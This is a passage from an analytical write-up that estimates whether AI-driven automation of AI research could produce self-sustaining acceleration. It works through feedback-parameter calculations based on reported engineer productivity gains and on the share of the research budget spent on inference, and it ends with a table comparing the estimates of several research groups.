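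They estimate that a point is currently worth about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent. At that time, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Multiplying 9% by 6.5 gives a feedback strength of a little under 0.6, on the same scale as r. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to work nearly 12 times as fast.

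The fourfold gain is the engineers' estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would put the feedback at 0.14 to 0.28 over the same 16 points. The engineers were also estimating the gain on their own tasks, but research depends on experiments as well. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort only about 1.6-fold, and the feedback is about 0.2.

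The average also hides any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a capability gain is rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the fourfold gain were accurate and had all come in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points would be worth about 17%, slightly above the threshold. They therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Chan and colleagues take the same calculation as a sign that the newest systems are probably getting close.

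Other assumptions could move the threshold itself:

- If algorithms help most in larger training runs, capability responds less to software on fixed chips than it does to training compute. The true figure would then be below 6.5, and each point would have to be worth more than 15%.
- The return to research could be higher than 1 if the tenfold estimate of annual software progress is right, and lower if the rapid growth in AI labour counts as effort. At a return of 2, a point would have to be worth only about 8%, and the reported gains would already be enough.
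- The index is an average over many benchmarks, and a point gained in mathematics may do little for AI research.

### How much of the budget would have to go on inference?

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the response of research effort to capability without asking engineers. If effective AI labour is K × C^γ, the response equals γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. They have no data on the share, so they do not put numbers into the formula. Their other values do, however, imply a minimum. With a return to research of 1, the condition becomes

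6.5 × γ × inference's share of research spending > 1

At a γ of 0.3, the company has to spend more than 51% of its research budget on inference for the feedback to exceed 1. At 0.15, it would have to spend more than 103%, so the feedback would stay just below 1 even if the whole budget went to inference.

Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still small. If it were 5%, a γ of 0.3 would imply that 16 points of capability raise research effort by only 27%, far less than Anthropic's engineers report. Self-reported gains are probably too high, but the formula's estimate may also be too low, because it assumes that a company already spends as much on AI labour as is worthwhile. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in six months suggests that it had been spending much too little.

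The minimum share also leaves out additional copies. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add inference efficiency as a second kind of software, with its own research and its own feedback loop. More capable models find ways to run models more cheaply, and the extra copies then help to find better training methods. Suppose that research on inference efficiency also has a return of 1. The condition then simplifies to

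(6.5 × γ + 1) × inference's share of research spending > 1

The extra 1 is the value of the copies. It lowers the required share to 34% at a γ of 0.3 and to 51% at 0.15, so counting both kinds of gain makes acceleration possible across the whole range of γ. If a fully automated company split its budget equally between inference and experiments, the feedback would be between 1.0 and 1.5, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 from better models alone and 0.5 from more copies alone.

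Cunningham and colleagues suspect that the loop through extra copies is weak for now, because agents in the NanoGPT tests gained little from more spending. If it stayed weak, the feedback parameter would fall back towards the range for better models alone.

### The feedback parameter under each convention

Forethought's chain includes a reduction for worsening returns, but the rows that use capability do not. The row for reported gains describes a company where people still do much of the research, while all the other rows describe full automation.

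| What the modeller counts | r or its equivalent | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency, with authors as research effort | 1.2 to 1.9 | Ho and Whitfill |
| The same, with labour as a third of the research input | 0.4 to 0.6 | recalculated |
| Copies plus quality, with all adjustments | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | Forethought |
| The same, with the exchange rate from machine-learning experiments | 1.0 | recalculated |
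| The same, with nothing for improvements after training | 0.8 | recalculated |
| The same, with nothing extra for more capable models | 0.6 | recalculated |
| Cheaper running of the same model, without the three reductions | 1 to 2 | Forethought |
| Cheaper running of the same model, with the three reductions | 0.3 to 0.6 | recalculated |
| Capability, using the gains that Anthropic's engineers report | just under 0.6 | recalculated from Cunningham and colleagues |
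| Capability alone, with half of research spending on inference | 0.5 to 1.0 | recalculated |
| Capability and copies, with half of research spending on inference | 1.0 to 1.5 | recalculated |
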